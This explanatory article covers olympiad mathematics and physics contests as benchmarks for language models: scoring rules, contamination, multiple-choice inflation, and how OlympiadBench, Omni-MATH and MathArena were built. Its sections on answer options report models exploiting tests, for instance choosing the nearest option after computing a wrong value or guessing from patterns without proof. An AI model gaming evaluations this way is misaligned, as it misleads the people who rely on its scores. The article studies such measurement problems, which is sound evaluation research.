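# Olympiad mathematics and physics problems as a test of AI models

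## What are olympiad problems, and why were they made a test for AI?

An olympiad is a competition for pre-university students built around a few new, hard problems. The best known in their subjects are the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the International Physics Olympiad (IPhO). Since about 2024, AI researchers have been giving problems from these and similar contests to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find where the models' reasoning fails. They usually gather the problems into a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that they can compare models.

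In *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, Chen (2026) reported that a Chinese company's model scored 42 out of 42 at the July 2026 IMO, a year after models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35. In *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, Bradford (2026), a New York high school student involved in the contests, found "a solid argument that AI has solved the IMO".

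### The International Mathematical Olympiad

Seven countries took part in the first International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), held in Romania in 1959. More than 110 countries now send teams of up to six students, all under 20 and not yet at university, according to the IMO. The students sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours, and calculators are not allowed. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). They usually get harder within each day, so problems 1 and 4 tend to be the easiest and problems 3 and 6 the hardest.

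The very first problem of 1959 gives the flavour, although modern ones are far harder. Contestants had to prove that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in its lowest terms for every natural number n. Trying out values of n gets nowhere, since there are infinitely many of them. The way through is to notice that

3(14n + 3) − 2(21n + 4) = 1.

Any whole number that divides both the top and the bottom of the fraction must also divide the left-hand side of this equation. So it divides 1, and the fraction cannot be simplified. The proof takes two lines and uses only school algebra. Finding the right combination is hard, and a student can't learn where to look from a list of formulas.

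Each solution earns between 0 and 7 points, for a maximum of 42 across the contest. Partial progress can earn partial credit, but the full 7 points require a complete and correct argument. The host country supplies markers, called coordinators, who go through each script with the leader and deputy leader of the student's team until both sides agree on a score. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to more senior coordinators and finally to the Jury, the body of team leaders that also chooses the problems. Few of the more than 600 contestants score 42, and in some years only one does, or none.

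A contestant's medal depends on how the others scored. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) quotes the rule that no more than half the contestants may receive a medal unless two thirds of the Jury approve, and that gold, silver and bronze must be in a ratio of roughly 1 : 2 : 3. Contestants with the same total get the same medal, so the Jury can seldom match these proportions exactly. In 2026 half the field was 333 students, and the closest the Jury could get was 313 medals or 349. It chose 349, of which 55 were gold, or about one for every twelve contestants. Since 2015 the Jury has debated the boundaries knowing how many medals each would produce but not the scores they correspond to, which makes it harder for team leaders to vote in their own students' interest.

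Gold medals are awarded by rank among that year's students, so the score needed for one changes with the difficulty of the exam. When a company announces a "gold-medal score" for its model, it means the model's score would have met that year's gold cutoff.

### The International Physics Olympiad

The physics contest tests laboratory work as well as theory. Under the IPhO's *Statutes of the International Physics Olympiads*, as the 2024 hosts published them, a country normally sends five students, who sit two five-hour exams with at least a day's rest in between. The theoretical exam has three problems and carries 30 points. The experimental exam has one or two problems and carries 20. 8% of contestants should receive gold, 25% gold or silver, 50% a medal, and 67% at least an honourable mention.

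The problems cover varied subjects. At the 2025 contest near Paris, the theory problems dealt with the distribution of mass in the Milky Way, a clock that runs on changes in atmospheric pressure, and the bubbles in champagne (Chandler, 2025, *France hosts 55th International Physics Olympiad*). For the experimental exam, students dropped steel balls into sand to find how the crater's width depends on the ball's energy, and built a balance to measure the horizontal part of the Earth's magnetic field. The 2026 theory problems covered hydrostatics, solar cookers and paramagnetic materials, which a magnet weakly attracts (Simmons, 2026, *High schoolers compete in European and International Physics Olympiads*). Some students had faulty kits for that year's experiment, on gas laws and vapour pressure, and the board had to revise the scoring.

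Answers in physics come in more forms than in mathematics. One part of a problem may require a number with its unit, another a formula in terms of given symbols, and another a graph, which students in the experimental exam plot from their own measurements. The parts usually share a single scenario, and later ones may rely on earlier results, so an early mistake can make later answers wrong. *OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of such problems, calls this structure "progressive".

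Researchers can give a model the theoretical exam as text and images, but they cannot easily give it the equipment for the experimental exam, so a model's "IPhO score" usually means its score on the theoretical exam alone.

### The American contests

Many of the scores that AI companies publish come from the contests used to select the American IMO team. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs these contests in stages. Students who do well in the first round of multiple-choice papers, the AMC 10 and AMC 12, go on to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Under the MAA's 2008 instructions to schools, each correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit and no penalty for a wrong answer. A computer can mark an AIME paper instantly, which largely explains the exam's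 popularity with AI developers.

The best students at that stage sit the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). It has the same format as the IMO, with six problems over two days and nine hours in all, and students must write out proofs. It therefore tests something rather different from the AIME, where a student or a model can get full marks without justifying any step.

The undergraduate counterpart is the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, which the MAA runs each December for students in the United States and Canada. It lasts six hours and has twelve problems worth ten points each, according to Northwestern University's *Putnam Competition* page. Putnam problems may use university mathematics, so the contest is not strictly an olympiad, but AI researchers often treat it as one. The exam is very hard, and the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*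 (2026) give a median score of 2 out of 120 among 4,335 entrants in December 2025, with an average of about 10 and a top score of 110. For 2026 the organisers replaced the two three-hour sessions with four ninety-minute ones because they anticipated that AI could cause security problems, according to Georgia Tech's *Putnam Competition* page.

### The models that take the tests

A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting the numbers inside it until it predicts well. They then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Given an olympiad problem, the model produces a solution piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images as input, so it can use a geometry figure or a circuit diagram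 as well as a written description.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens the patterns of working that led to correct answers. As it works, the model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Longer working takes more computing time and, up to a point, yields more correct answers. Some systems also make several attempts at once. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, describe a mode of Google's Gemini model that explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them before it answers.

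OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Most earlier scores come from models that answered more or less immediately, with a few lines of working at most, which matters when interpreting those results.

### Why olympiad problems make a useful test

The problems are new each year, and their setters try to keep them secret. For the IMO, participating countries send in proposals, a committee in the host country draws up a shortlist, and the Jury picks the final six. For the IPhO, the host country writes the problems, and the statutes require everyone at the meeting that approves them to keep them secret. A model whose training ended before the exam cannot have been trained on the questions, whereas a textbook exercise may appear in its training data many times, along with the answer, which researchers call contamination. But Kedlaya posts each year's Putnam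 problems and solutions in *Putnam Archive* within days of the contest, and the other olympiads' problems soon reach the internet too, so a score on last month's olympiad is better evidence than a score on one from 2015.

Olympiad problems also need little specialist knowledge. Under the IPhO statutes, secondary school students should be able to solve the problems with standard high school mathematics, and the text of a problem must explain any facts it uses from outside the syllabus. A model that cannot solve an IMO problem almost certainly has all the facts it needs, so its failure must come from how it uses them.

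Success is harder to interpret. Bradford has heard some people in the contest world dismiss AI's results because setters design the problems for techniques a keen high schooler would know, while an AI system can draw on a vast body of mathematics. The objection has some merit, since a student who has never met the relevant theorem has to invent a way around it, but a model may just recall it. Bradford nonetheless considers the ability notable and useful, partly because many old problems have no readily available solution and students who are stuck can now get one. But Bradford finds that models that solve olympiad problems are still poor at writing good new ones.

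Ordinary school exercises mostly test whether someone can carry out a method they already know, but an olympiad problem can rarely be solved with one standard formula. The solver typically has to find a sequence of ideas that make sense only in light of one another, and build them into an argument without gaps.

Evaluators can also use the official solutions and marking schemes that organisers prepare for the contests. The marking schemes list the steps that earn points and the errors that lose them. Writing comparable material for a few hundred hard problems would take a team of experts a long time. At the IPhO, the board of team leaders discusses the solutions and marking guidelines before each exam, and three of its members attend when the graders settle the final version. Luong and Lockhart report that in 2025 IMO coordinators marked several companies' AI solutions by the criteria they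 use for students.

The contests also provide human scores for comparison, from 666 students at the 2026 IMO, nearly 400 at that year's IPhO and more than 4,000 at the latest Putnam. These scores put a model's result in context. On the 2025 Putnam, for example, even 30 points out of 120 was three times the average. But IMO contestants are the six best students each country could find, often after years of training, so matching them is little evidence of how a model compares with an ordinary student or a professional mathematician.

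### How the earlier tests filled up

Evaluators turned to olympiad problems partly because easier tests were becoming too easy for language models. Since 2021, the standard measures of the models' mathematical ability had been GSM8K and MATH, two sets of school-level problems that were difficult for models when they were released. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, all elementary word problems that take at most eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH has 5,000 test questions at the level of school competitions, each with a number or a short expression as the answer.

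By early 2024, though, He and colleagues reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had reached 97.0% on GSM8K and 84.3% on MATH with special prompting techniques. That left about 40 wrong answers on GSM8K. A better model could gain at most three percentage points, and a few errors in the answer key could obscure the difference between two strong models. GSM8K was saturated, meaning that the best scores were so close to the maximum that the test no longer separated the models. GPT-4 still missed nearly 800 questions on MATH, but He and colleagues expected that test to become saturated too, and reasoning models closed most of the gap within the next two years.

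The mismatch between these scores and what the models could do bothered He and colleagues. GPT-4's scores were nearly perfect, yet language models could not do expert-level mathematics on their own and were not ready to help mathematicians with complex problems. The tests were probably too easy to reveal the remaining difficulties, since it was hard to believe that these had nothing to do with reasoning.

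The existing physics question sets were worse. Most were multiple choice at elementary or high school level, and many had no images, although much of physics depends on diagrams. Olympiads offered harder problems in both subjects, with figures and worked solutions. When He and colleagues tested the image-reading version of GPT-4 on their own collection of olympiad and Chinese college-entrance problems, it averaged 17.97%.

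## How do open-ended problems differ from multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions?

He and colleagues wanted questions that were open-ended as well as harder. Olympiad problems have no list of options and no blank to fill, and the researchers hoped the answers would reveal more of how a model reasons.

A grader can only mark what the solver hands in, which is a letter on a multiple-choice test, a number or formula on a fill-in-the-blank or other short-answer test, and the whole argument at the IMO. A solver can arrive at the right letter or number without understanding the problem.

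### Choosing from a list

The simplest way to earn undeserved marks on a multiple-choice test is to guess. Suppose that a model can solve a fraction p of the questions and picks at random on the rest, and that every question has k options. Its expected score is

s = p + (1 − p)/k.

If a model can solve 30% of the questions and guesses at random among five options on the rest, its average score is s = 0.3 + 0.7/5 = 0.44, or 44%. A model that can't solve any of the questions still scores 20% on average. When each question has k options, an evaluator can use the model's score s to estimate the fraction of questions it can solve, p = (s − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k).

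That estimate is too high when the model guesses better than chance. If it can rule out two of the five options on every question it can't solve, its expected score rises to about 53%, and working backwards from that score suggests it solved 42% of the questions instead of 30%. A solver can also test the options in the problem. To find which of five whole numbers satisfies x³ + x = 130, it can try each one until 5 works, without knowing how to solve a cubic equation.

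Sometimes the options alone give away the answer to a multiple-choice question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects with ten options per question, it was right 41% of the time, against 10% by chance. Without that training, the same model scored 23%. A model that sees the question may not use these clues, so the 41% doesn't measure how much any published score is inflated.

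Adding more options does not reliably fix the problem. MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo to an older exam that had four options per question, and the leak got worse relative to chance. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted* (2025) compares five and eleven options on the same school arithmetic problems and finds no significant difference for GPT-4o or Meta's Llama models. The longer list lowers the success rate of blind guessing from 20% to 9%, but a model that can do the arithmetic seldom needs to guess.

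### Giving a short answer

A blind guess at an AIME answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. A model that can solve 30% of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest would score 30.07% on average. Blind guessing is even less likely to succeed on the hardest tier of *FrontierMath*, a benchmark of advanced mathematics from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), problem writers for that tier had to choose questions whose answer is a single exact number of at least about 20 digits.

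But a solver who is stuck rarely has to guess blindly, partly because answers to mathematics problems are not spread evenly over the possible numbers. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) sorts the answers to the 7,500 training problems in MATH by form. Small integers make up 24.41% of them, and on those problems a random guess among small integers would be right 4.76% of the time, about once in 21 tries.

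A better method is to work out a few small cases and look for a pattern. Problem 3 of the 2026 IMO has two players mark up to n points each on a stick, cut it at all the marks and take turns claiming pieces. Contestants had to find the largest share the first player can guarantee. That share is 2/3 for n = 1, 4/7 for n = 2 and 8/15 for n = 3. Someone who found the first two values might well guess the third, and then the general formula, 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). The proof takes several pages in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* by Evan Chen (2026).

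A pattern that holds for the first few cases can also fail later. If you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the largest number of regions you can make is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, but for six points it is 31 rather than the 32 that doubling would give.

Models take such shortcuts. Sun, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning*, describe OpenAI's o3-mini assuming that two sides of a figure were equal because the problem looked symmetrical, without showing that this gave the best value. They saw similar guesses on AIME problems. For their own benchmark they chose problems where they expected guesses to fail. On one, a model that assumed symmetry answered 3081 when the correct answer was 2625. Their evidence comes from individual cases, and they could not measure how often models guess. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), in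 which experts examined written solutions, reports more trial and error and more "proof by example" on problems with a final answer. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) notes that generalising from small cases may work when only a numerical answer is required, but it fails as a proof.

In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) modified olympiad problems, for example by replacing a general n with a specific value to make patterns harder to spot. They still think guessing a short answer is often far easier than deriving it.

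### One problem in three formats

The first problem on the IMO (2026) paper starts with 2026 integers greater than 1 on a blackboard. In each move, a player called Confucius picks two of them that are still greater than 1, m and n, and replaces them with

gcd(m, n) and lcm(m, n)/gcd(m, n).

The greatest common divisor (gcd) is the largest whole number that divides both numbers, and the least common multiple (lcm) is the smallest positive whole number that both divide. Confucius continues for as long as he can. Contestants had to prove that exactly one number greater than 1 remains at the end, and that this number, M, does not depend on his choices.

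An examiner could turn this into a multiple-choice question by starting with just 12 and 18 and asking which number remains: 1, 2, 3, 6 or 36. A solver can rule out 1 because M is greater than 1. Since 12 is 2 × 2 × 3 and 18 is 2 × 3 × 3, swapping the 2s and 3s just swaps the two numbers, so the answer should have as many factors of 2 as of 3. That rules out 2 and 3. A solver who then guesses between 6 and 36 has an even chance of full marks without having made a move.

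Without the list, the solver has to calculate the answer. The gcd of 12 and 18 is 6 and their lcm is 36, so the first move produces 6 and 36/6 = 6. The second produces 6 and 1. The answer is 6, which earns full marks even if the solver wrongly believes that M is always the gcd of the starting numbers. Starting from 4 and 8 would expose the mistake. The moves lead to 4 and 2, then 2 and 2, then 2 and 1, so M is 2, but the gcd of 4 and 8 is 4.

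The example with 12 and 18 also doesn't show whether the order of moves matters, since with two numbers there is only one move to make. If the board also has a 4, Confucius has a choice. He can reduce 12 and 18 to 6 and 1 as before, and then 6 and 4 become 2 and 6, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 6. Or he can begin with 4 and 12, which become 4 and 3, then 1 and 12, and then reduce 12 and 18 as before. Both orders end in 6, which is encouraging, but the real problem has 2026 unspecified numbers, and nobody can try every case.

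Chen's proof covers them all in a few lines. For the first part, if m and n have no common factor, the move turns them into 1 and mn. This adds a 1 that no later move can change and leaves the product of all the numbers on the board the same. If m and n do have a common factor, the move makes the product smaller. The product is a positive whole number, so it can't keep falling, and the board has room for only 2026 ones, so the moves must end. They end when fewer than two numbers greater than 1 remain. At least one always remains, because every move produces one.

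For the second part, let q be any prime, appearing x times in the factorisation of m and y times in that of n, with x no larger than y. It then appears x times in the gcd and y times in the lcm, so it appears y − x times in lcm/gcd. The move therefore turns the pair of exponents (x, y) into (x, y − x). Euclid's method for finding a gcd repeats this same subtraction of the smaller number from the larger, which never changes the gcd of the pair. The gcd of all 2026 exponents of q therefore stays the same throughout. At the end every number except M is 1, so the other exponents are all 0 and the gcd equals the exponent of q in M. The starting numbers thus determine how often each prime appears in M, whichever moves Confucius makes.

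For 12 and 18, the exponents of 2 are 2 and 1, and the exponents of 3 are 1 and 2. Both pairs have gcd 1, so M = 2 × 3 = 6. The proof gives the same answer as the quick calculation, but it also explains why the answer is right, and the same reasoning gives M = 2 for 4 and 8. A lucky guess without a proof earns almost no credit in a problem like this, though a written solution can still earn undeserved credit if the solver has memorised it or the grader misses a gap.

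### The same questions with and without options

Several groups have measured how much answer options help by giving models the same questions with and without them. Chandak and colleagues did this with the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, which is the closest of these tests to olympiad mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, solved about 52% of the problems when it had to produce the answer and scored much higher when it was given options. Of the problems it got right in only one format, 85% were ones it got right with the options.

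Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) made a broader comparison in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, testing 27 models on 15 benchmarks. They kept only questions that make sense without their options. For the mathematics problems, the wrong options included mistakes that other models had made. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before they began to reason. For nearly every model, the advantage was larger than random guessing could explain.

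Raman and colleagues looked at cases where a reasoning model answered correctly only when it was given the options. In about 23% of them, the model had worked out a slightly wrong answer and picked the nearest option. When models had to reason before seeing the options and then choose a letter without further working, multiple-choice scores were again a good guide to what they could do unaided. This suggests that the problem comes largely from letting models reason about the options.

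More recent models show the same gap. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 670 calculation problems in atmospheric science. In one condition, the model chose among four options. In the other, it saw no options and had to write a short program to compute the answer, which counted as correct if it was within 5% of the official value. The table gives the results for the three models tested in both conditions. Only Gemini used its reasoning mode.

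| Model | With options | With options, corrected for guessing | Without options, within 5% | Without options, within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 49.6% | 53.0% |

Accepting looser answers hardly narrowed the gap, so near misses explain little of it. Faulty answer keys explain part of it. Ran and colleagues found defects in 19 of the 67 templates behind the problems. Excluding those templates gives a more reliable gap of 12 to 27 points across all the models they compared, after correction for guessing. Having to write a program could also have held some models back, but on the group's own problems the capable models did about equally well with a program and in prose.

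When shown the answer options, a model in this experiment often reached the same badly wrong value as it had without them, then chose the nearest option. In the clearest cases, it wrote that its result was not among the options but still received credit.

Researchers disagree about which models benefit most from answer options. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) pooled the 20 options from five questions about the same text into one list and asked the model to match each question with its answer. This reduced the chance of guessing all five correctly from about one in 1,000 to one in 1.9 million. The strongest model lost 3 percentage points and the weakest lost 24, which suggests that weak models had relied more on eliminating poor options. The loss disappeared when the researchers filled the list with options unrelated to the text, so the list's length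 did not cause it.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports a similar result. In 850 paired tests on news questions, accuracy was 86.9% with answer options and 70% to 71% without, and the weakest model gained twice as much from the options as the strongest. But Raman and colleagues found the biggest gains among large models and reasoning models. Test conditions may partly explain the difference. Eltahir and colleagues had their models answer with little or no reasoning, whereas a model that reasons at length has time to extract more from the options.

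It is also unclear whether the format changes how models rank. In the news tests, the ranking was the same in both formats, but Chandak and colleagues saw several models change rank on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Answer options can also lower reasoning models' scores. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models did substantially better on puzzles about what people believe when the options were removed. When given options, they tended to look for reasons to support one of them instead of working through the story.

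Comparisons that use different questions for each format are weaker evidence. On *MMSciBench*, a collection of Chinese high school problems by Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 68.82% on multiple-choice questions and 46.50% on the other questions, but the others may have been harder.

### Two meanings of "open-ended"

The term "open-ended" is confusing because researchers use it in two ways. *OlympiadBench* uses it for questions that have a definite final answer but no options to choose from. The answer may be a number, an expression, an equation, an interval or a tuple (an ordered list, such as coordinates). The benchmark contains 6,728 of these questions. Its other 1,748 problems ask for a proof, and it classes them separately as theorem proving. GPT-4V's average score of 17.97% covers only the final-answer questions, because He and colleagues knew of no accurate way to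 mark proofs by computer. They checked only a sample of the model's proofs by hand.

Even GSM8K's elementary word problems are open-ended by this definition, and He and colleagues list them as such. They treat fill-in-the-blank questions as a different type, but a computer marks both by comparing the answer with a key.

In the broader sense, an open-ended problem is any problem without answer options that the solver answers with a worked solution, including a proof. All six problems of the 2026 IMO fit this definition. Only Problems 3, 4 and 5 would count as open-ended in *OlympiadBench*, because they require a value, a set of angles or a function, while the other three require only proofs.

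Knowing what the grader marked is therefore more informative. Final-answer grading scores only the number or expression at the end of a solution, while proof grading scores the whole argument. A model that guessed the formula in Problem 3 would get full marks under final-answer grading and little or nothing under proof grading.

### What openness costs

Multiple choice has lasted, both in school contests such as the AMC and the Kangaroo and in AI research, because a computer can mark a letter instantly and without dispute. Short answers used to be harder to mark because the same number or formula can be written in many ways, but marking them has become much cheaper now that a language model can compare an answer with the official one. Chandak and colleagues tested 17 models on two benchmarks and found that evaluating them this way cost no more than using multiple choice. The models wrote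 longer responses when given options, because they often solved the problem first and then, if their result was not listed, tried again or examined each option in turn.

Many multiple-choice questions can't be converted to open-ended ones, however, because they are too vague without their options. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of those they examined.

Proofs are still expensive to grade. There is no single correct text to compare them with, so the grader has to follow an unfamiliar argument and decide whether each step holds. Luong and colleagues built an automatic grader for proofs but still relied on human experts for their main results because the program was not yet a full substitute. They write that the time and money experts require limit how much research of this kind anyone can do. Their proof benchmark has 60 problems, compared with 400 in their short-answer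 benchmark.

Marks for proofs are also easier to dispute. Two competent graders can agree that a proof has a gap but disagree about whether to deduct one point or six.

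## How is an olympiad benchmark built, and how are short answers checked?

A computer can mark thousands of short answers in minutes, but only after someone has collected the problems, cleaned them up and attached a correct answer to each. OlympiadBench (He et al.), for example, started from a list of contests on Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a website for competition mathematics, and chose among them by difficulty, language, number of problems and whether the papers were public.

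### From exam papers to a data set

The English part of OlympiadBench includes 509 IMO problems from 2006 to 2022. The IMO had only 102 problems in those years, so most of the 509 presumably come from the shortlists that the Jury chooses from. The English part also includes 381 IPhO questions from 17 exams, so each part of a problem must count as a separate question. Other problems come from contests such as the American Regions Mathematics League and the Asian Physics Olympiad.

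The Chinese part of OlympiadBench combines regional and national contests with practice questions for the gaokao, the college entrance exam. He et al. added the gaokao questions so that smaller models could solve some of the problems. The gaokao questions made up 66% of the first version, so an OlympiadBench score mostly reflects performance on questions below olympiad level.

The papers were PDF files, which He and colleagues converted to text with Mathpix, a program that recognises printed formulas. Such programs make mistakes, and a lost minus sign or exponent can make a problem unsolvable, so team members compared the text with the original pages. They then divided each item into a problem, a worked solution and a final answer. The automatic marking uses only the final answer.

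The same problem can appear in several contests with slightly different wording. To find duplicates, the team used a small language model trained on mathematical text to turn each problem into a list of numbers, or vector. It then compared the vectors u and v of two problems by their cosine similarity,

cos θ = (u · v)/(|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. A high value suggests that two items are the same problem, even if they have few words in common.

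Finally, annotators labelled each item by topic and type. In the first version, 73% of the items were mathematics and the rest physics, 74% were in Chinese, and 57% had at least one image. Physics questions that depend on earlier parts have a "context" field with those parts and their official answers. For example, in one problem from the 2021 IPhO, part C.2 uses a quantity β defined in part B.1. A model tested on C.2 receives the correct answer to B.1, an advantage that students don't have.

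### Two versions and their scores

The first version of the paper reports 8,952 problems, and the revised version reports 8,476. The table compares the two versions and includes the scores of GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that can read images.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | 8,952 | 8,476 |
| Problems with a final answer | 7,254 | 6,728 |
| Proof problems | 1,698 | 1,748 |
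| GPT-4V, overall | 17.23% | 17.97% |
| GPT-4V, mathematics | 20.35% | 21.70% |
| GPT-4V, physics | 11.28% | 10.74% |

The total fell by 476, but the number of proof problems rose by 50, so He and colleagues must have removed some problems and reclassified or added others, probably as they found mistakes in the data. The change hardly affected GPT-4V's scores.

The overall score gives every question equal weight, and about two thirds of the scored questions were mathematics. Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max came second with 10.09%, and Google's Gemini-Pro-Vision scored 4.22%. GPT-4V did better on questions without images, at 29.07%. He and colleagues also read 81 of GPT-4V's proofs for problems from Chinese contests and accepted six, all fairly simple or classic results.

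These results are from early 2024, before reasoning models. More recent scores reported under the same name may cover only a fraction of the benchmark. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), for example, samples 125 problems from each of four topics, drawing only on the 674 English competition mathematics problems that have a final answer and no image. A score on that sample can't be compared with 17.97%. The closest figure from 2024 is GPT-4V's 28.93% on English competition mathematics without images.

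### Larger and harder collections

Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) built *Omni-MATH*, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad problems, to test mathematics alone, because a model can fail a mixed test for other reasons, such as misreading an image. By their count, OlympiadBench had only 675 olympiad mathematics problems in English without images, and OlympicArena, a collection of 11,163 problems from several subjects, had 2,036 such problems.

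To find that many, Gao and colleagues went beyond official contest websites to the AoPS wiki, which has accepted solutions, and the AoPS forum, where anyone can post a solution. They discarded most of what they collected there.

| Source | Collected | After automatic filtering | After human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest websites | 3,750 | 3,596 | 3,242 |
| AoPS wiki | 8,575 | 298 | 298 |
| AoPS forum | 17,502 | 1,100 | 888 |

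For forum problems, a program extracted the final answers from the posted solutions. It rejected a problem if it found fewer than three answers or if the answers differed. Agreement is decent evidence that an answer is right, but posters may have copied one another or made the same mistake. Two annotators therefore checked each of the remaining 1,100 problems and put the accuracy at 92.7%. After removing the inconsistent cases, the team checked a sample of 150 and found that 97.3% were accurate. If that sample was typical, about 24 of the 888 forum problems still have a wrong answer.

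Omni-MATH also rates each problem's difficulty on a scale up to 10. It uses AoPS ratings for contests that AoPS has rated. For the rest, OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the difficulty from rated examples. The best model in 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini, solved 60.54% of the problems, including 82.23% of those in the easiest of four difficulty bands and 42.69% of those in the hardest. GPT-4o solved 30.49% of all the problems.

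The choice of problems can affect which model scores highest. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), o1 and o3-mini did best on the AIME, but DeepSeek R1 beat both on Omni-MATH. The paper takes this as a sign that R1 handles varied problems better. Alternatively, R1's training data may have included more of the Omni-MATH problems, which are old and public.

Sun and colleagues built a smaller, harder benchmark, OlymMATH, with 350 problems in both English and Chinese. Of these, 200 have numerical answers that a program can check by rule. The other 150 come with versions in Lean, a language for writing proofs in which a computer checks every step. *RIMO* (2025) describes the 200 numerical problems as a mix of AIME-level and true olympiad problems. It notes that even numerical answers can be awkward to mark, since some take forms such as √(4 + √5).

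### Using each contest as it happens

To avoid contamination, *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on each new contest a few hours or days after it took place. HiPhO, a physics benchmark, also uses recent olympiads.

MathArena adds contests as they take place. In 2025 it began with the AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) in February and had reached the IMO by July. Including some problems from the programming site Project Euler, it then had 162 problems. For each contest, the team copied the problems into a standard format and checked them for typing errors. Each model then attempted every final-answer problem four times, and its score was the average. The public leaderboard shows a warning next to any model released after the contest, because its developers could have trained it on the problems.

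The drawback is that each contest is small. Balunovic and colleagues treat every answer as an independent trial with the same chance of success, p, so that the standard error of a score based on N answers is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

An AIME season has 30 problems, so four attempts at each make 120 attempts. For a model that scores 90%, the standard error is then about 2.7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 5.4 points on either side. Pooling four contests narrowed the interval for GPT-5, which averaged 91.3%, to 2.4 points on either side. That was still too wide to separate it from the next few models, so its rank could have been anywhere from first to fourth. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because four attempts at the same problem are not independent.

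Fresh problems don't stay difficult for long, either. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026) report that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the AIME and the February HMMT of 2026. They have since replaced MathArena's contest benchmarks with questions from new research papers.

### Keeping only the problems that models fail

Before that, the MathArena team had tried to build a final-answer test that the best models could not yet pass. In August 2025 they searched that year's contests for difficult problems, converting proof problems to final-answer ones when this didn't make them much easier. They gave GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5 four attempts each at every candidate problem. Twelve problems that no model solved became MathArena Apex, and another 48 that at least one model solved became the Apex Shortlist.

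Keeping only the problems that certain models failed puts those models at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each solve 80 out of 100 problems, and their failures are unrelated. If an evaluator keeps only the 20 problems that A failed, A scores zero and B scores about 80%. Real models tend to fail many of the same problems, so the disadvantage is usually smaller, but it is still there.

Some of the failures are also bad luck. If each of the four models had a one in ten chance of solving a problem on any attempt, all 16 attempts would fail with probability 0.9¹⁶, so about 19% of such problems would get into Apex. The same models would solve a few of them if they tried again, so their score of zero on the selection attempts underestimates their ability. New attempts remove the effect of this bad luck, but a model that wasn't used in the selection still has an advantage. When a later model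 beats GPT-5 on Apex, part of the gap comes from how the problems were chosen.

Selecting questions that models fail also collects faulty ones, since no model can reliably match a wrong official answer. Suppose 12 of 1,200 candidate problems are faulty, and the models fail all of them along with 12 sound ones. Faulty problems then rise from 1% of the candidates to half of the selection. Something like this happened with Apex, which had 24 questions at a late stage. Dekoninck and colleagues had to remove half of them after a long check of the problems and their human solutions. By 2026 the best score was 80% on Apex and 94% on the Shortlist.

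### Checking an answer

Suppose the official answer to a problem is √2/2 and a model's final answer is 1/√2. The two are equal, but a program that compares them character by character would mark the model wrong.

The checking program must first find the final answer in the model's working. MathArena instructs the model to box its final answer with a standard typesetting command, which the program then searches for. OlympiadBench also specifies in its prompt what type of answer to give and whether there is more than one, which makes marking easier but gives the model a small hint.

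OlympiadBench's program then compares the model's answer with the official one. If the text is identical, the answer is correct. Otherwise, the test depends on the type of answer:

- For an interval or a tuple, such as (0, 0, 0), the program compares the corresponding parts one by one.
- A number must be within a set tolerance of the official value. The default is 10⁻⁸, and physics problems can have a wider one.
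- For an equation, the program moves everything to one side and divides one result by the other. With x² + y² = 1 and 2x² + 2y² = 2, for example, the ratio is always 2, so the equations are equivalent.
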